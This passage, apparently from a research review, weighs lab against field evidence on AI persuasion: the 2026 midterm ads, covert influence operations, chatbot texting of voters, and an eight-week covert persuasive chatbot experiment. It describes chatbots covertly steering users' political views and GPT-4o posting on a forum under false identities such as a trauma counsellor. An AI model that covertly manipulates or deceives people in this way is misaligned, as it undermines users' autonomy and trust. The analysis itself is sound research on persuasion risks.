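The choice of model raises the same problem. In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 shifted views on UBI by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. On the platform, participants got DeepSeek by default and could switch to the slower, more capable Claude. Only 28 percent did so during the eight weeks, so most participants never used the more persuasive model.

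### The missing effect in 2026

If language models can out-persuade experts, their influence should be visible somewhere. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for it in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and in foreign influence operations, and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

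Tadepalli's explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments because the participants have already agreed to listen. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reached a similar view two months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon argues that persuading people is easy, getting their attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

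The election results are weak evidence for this. The polls were wrong by four points, so nobody could detect a one-point shift caused by AI, even though such a shift could decide a close race. The Republicans might also have lost by more without their ads. The money may have gone into producing cheap AI-generated videos without testing which ones worked. The influence operations that investigators catch may be less skilful than the ones they miss.

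Better evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. It reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and that between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If everyone who replied moved by 10 percentage points, which is a generous assumption, the average effect on the voters contacted would be 0.17 points. Using the most persuasive configuration that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, which had an effect of 15.9 points, would raise this average to 0.27 points, an increase of 59 percent but only 0.1 points.

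Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments, and judges current AI to be somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional in persuasiveness. That may be a fair judgement of how much influence AI has now, but it is a less reliable guide to what someone determined to persuade people with AI could achieve, because current influence also depends on how many people use AI for persuasion and how well they use it.

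### Choosing messages for attention

Someone worried about the upper tail could reply that a sender can select for attention as well as for persuasion. This might work, since doubling the reply rate in the texting figures from 1.7 to 3.4 percent would raise the average effect to 0.34 percentage points, a larger increase than switching to the most persuasive configuration would bring. Replies are also much easier to count than changes of mind, so a campaign could test many opening lines at little expense.

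A message's influence depends on its effect on readers multiplied by the share of people who read it. If message A moves its readers by 12 pp but only 1 percent of people read it, its average effect is 0.12 pp. If message B moves its readers by 6 pp and 3 percent read it, its average effect is 0.18 pp. B has more influence and would rank first by number of readers, but a survey would rank A first. Ranking by number of readers could be just as misleading, though, if the most popular message were a joke that persuaded nobody.

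The eight-week experiment suggests that attention and persuasion can conflict. The researchers generated new replies, under the overtly persuasive instruction, to 437 messages that participants had written to the covert chatbot. They scored the original and new replies with a model trained to predict which replies users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. Where the overt reply mentioned UBI, the covert one scored higher 80 percent of the time.

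Even the covert version made users more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11. But they sent about as many messages as the other participants during the eight weeks, so these opinions had not clearly changed how much they used it. The conflict between persuading users and keeping them limits a company that wants them to return, but it matters less to a campaign that needs only one conversation with each voter.

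### When people are already listening

Experimental results should also carry over better when people come to a chatbot for advice, because it already has their attention. Participants in the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues wanted recommendations, and a persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share who picked a sponsored book. Choosing what to buy is an everyday activity, but the stakes in that experiment were low. Linch points out that the donation experiment has the same weakness, because the sums were fractions of a pound.

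Chatbots have fewer opportunities to persuade people about politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up about 5.75 percent. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. Still, if a chatbot has enough users, even 0.01 percent of conversations involves many people.

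Linch describes a case in which a model seems to have done better in the field than in a test. Graders in OpenAI's test placed GPT-4o's replies at about the 78th percentile of replies on the forum Change My View. When researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum, its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed people's minds. People post there to have their views challenged, so the model's audience wanted to listen.

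However, the two percentiles are not really comparable, because OpenAI's graders rated how persuasive the replies seemed, while the Zurich researchers looked at whether people changed their minds. The forum accounts also had false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. This deception may have contributed as much to the higher percentile as the willing audience did. The Zurich result does show that a test that forbids deception can underestimate what a dishonest sender would achieve.

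### What a missing average says about rare effects

The remaining reply is that field experiments are poor at detecting rare effects. This is true of the eight-week experiment, because its average would barely change if the covert chatbot completely converted or severely harmed a very small number of users.

The reply is much weaker for elections, because they depend on the total effect. In the advertising experiment, the confidence interval rules out a net rise in turnout of more than 0.17 percentage points. If the ads had persuaded even one in 200 people to vote who otherwise wouldn't have, and put nobody off voting, the experiment would have detected it. A rare effect too small to show up among 2 million people can decide only an extremely close election.

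Aggarwal and colleagues tested the ads that one organization chose to run, and Velez and colleagues tested one carefully developed instruction. Neither result rules out a rare, much more effective message that nobody has yet tried in the field. But a field experiment that finds no average effect doesn't make such a message any more likely. Supporting that possibility requires evidence that strong messages exist and keep their lead outside surveys.
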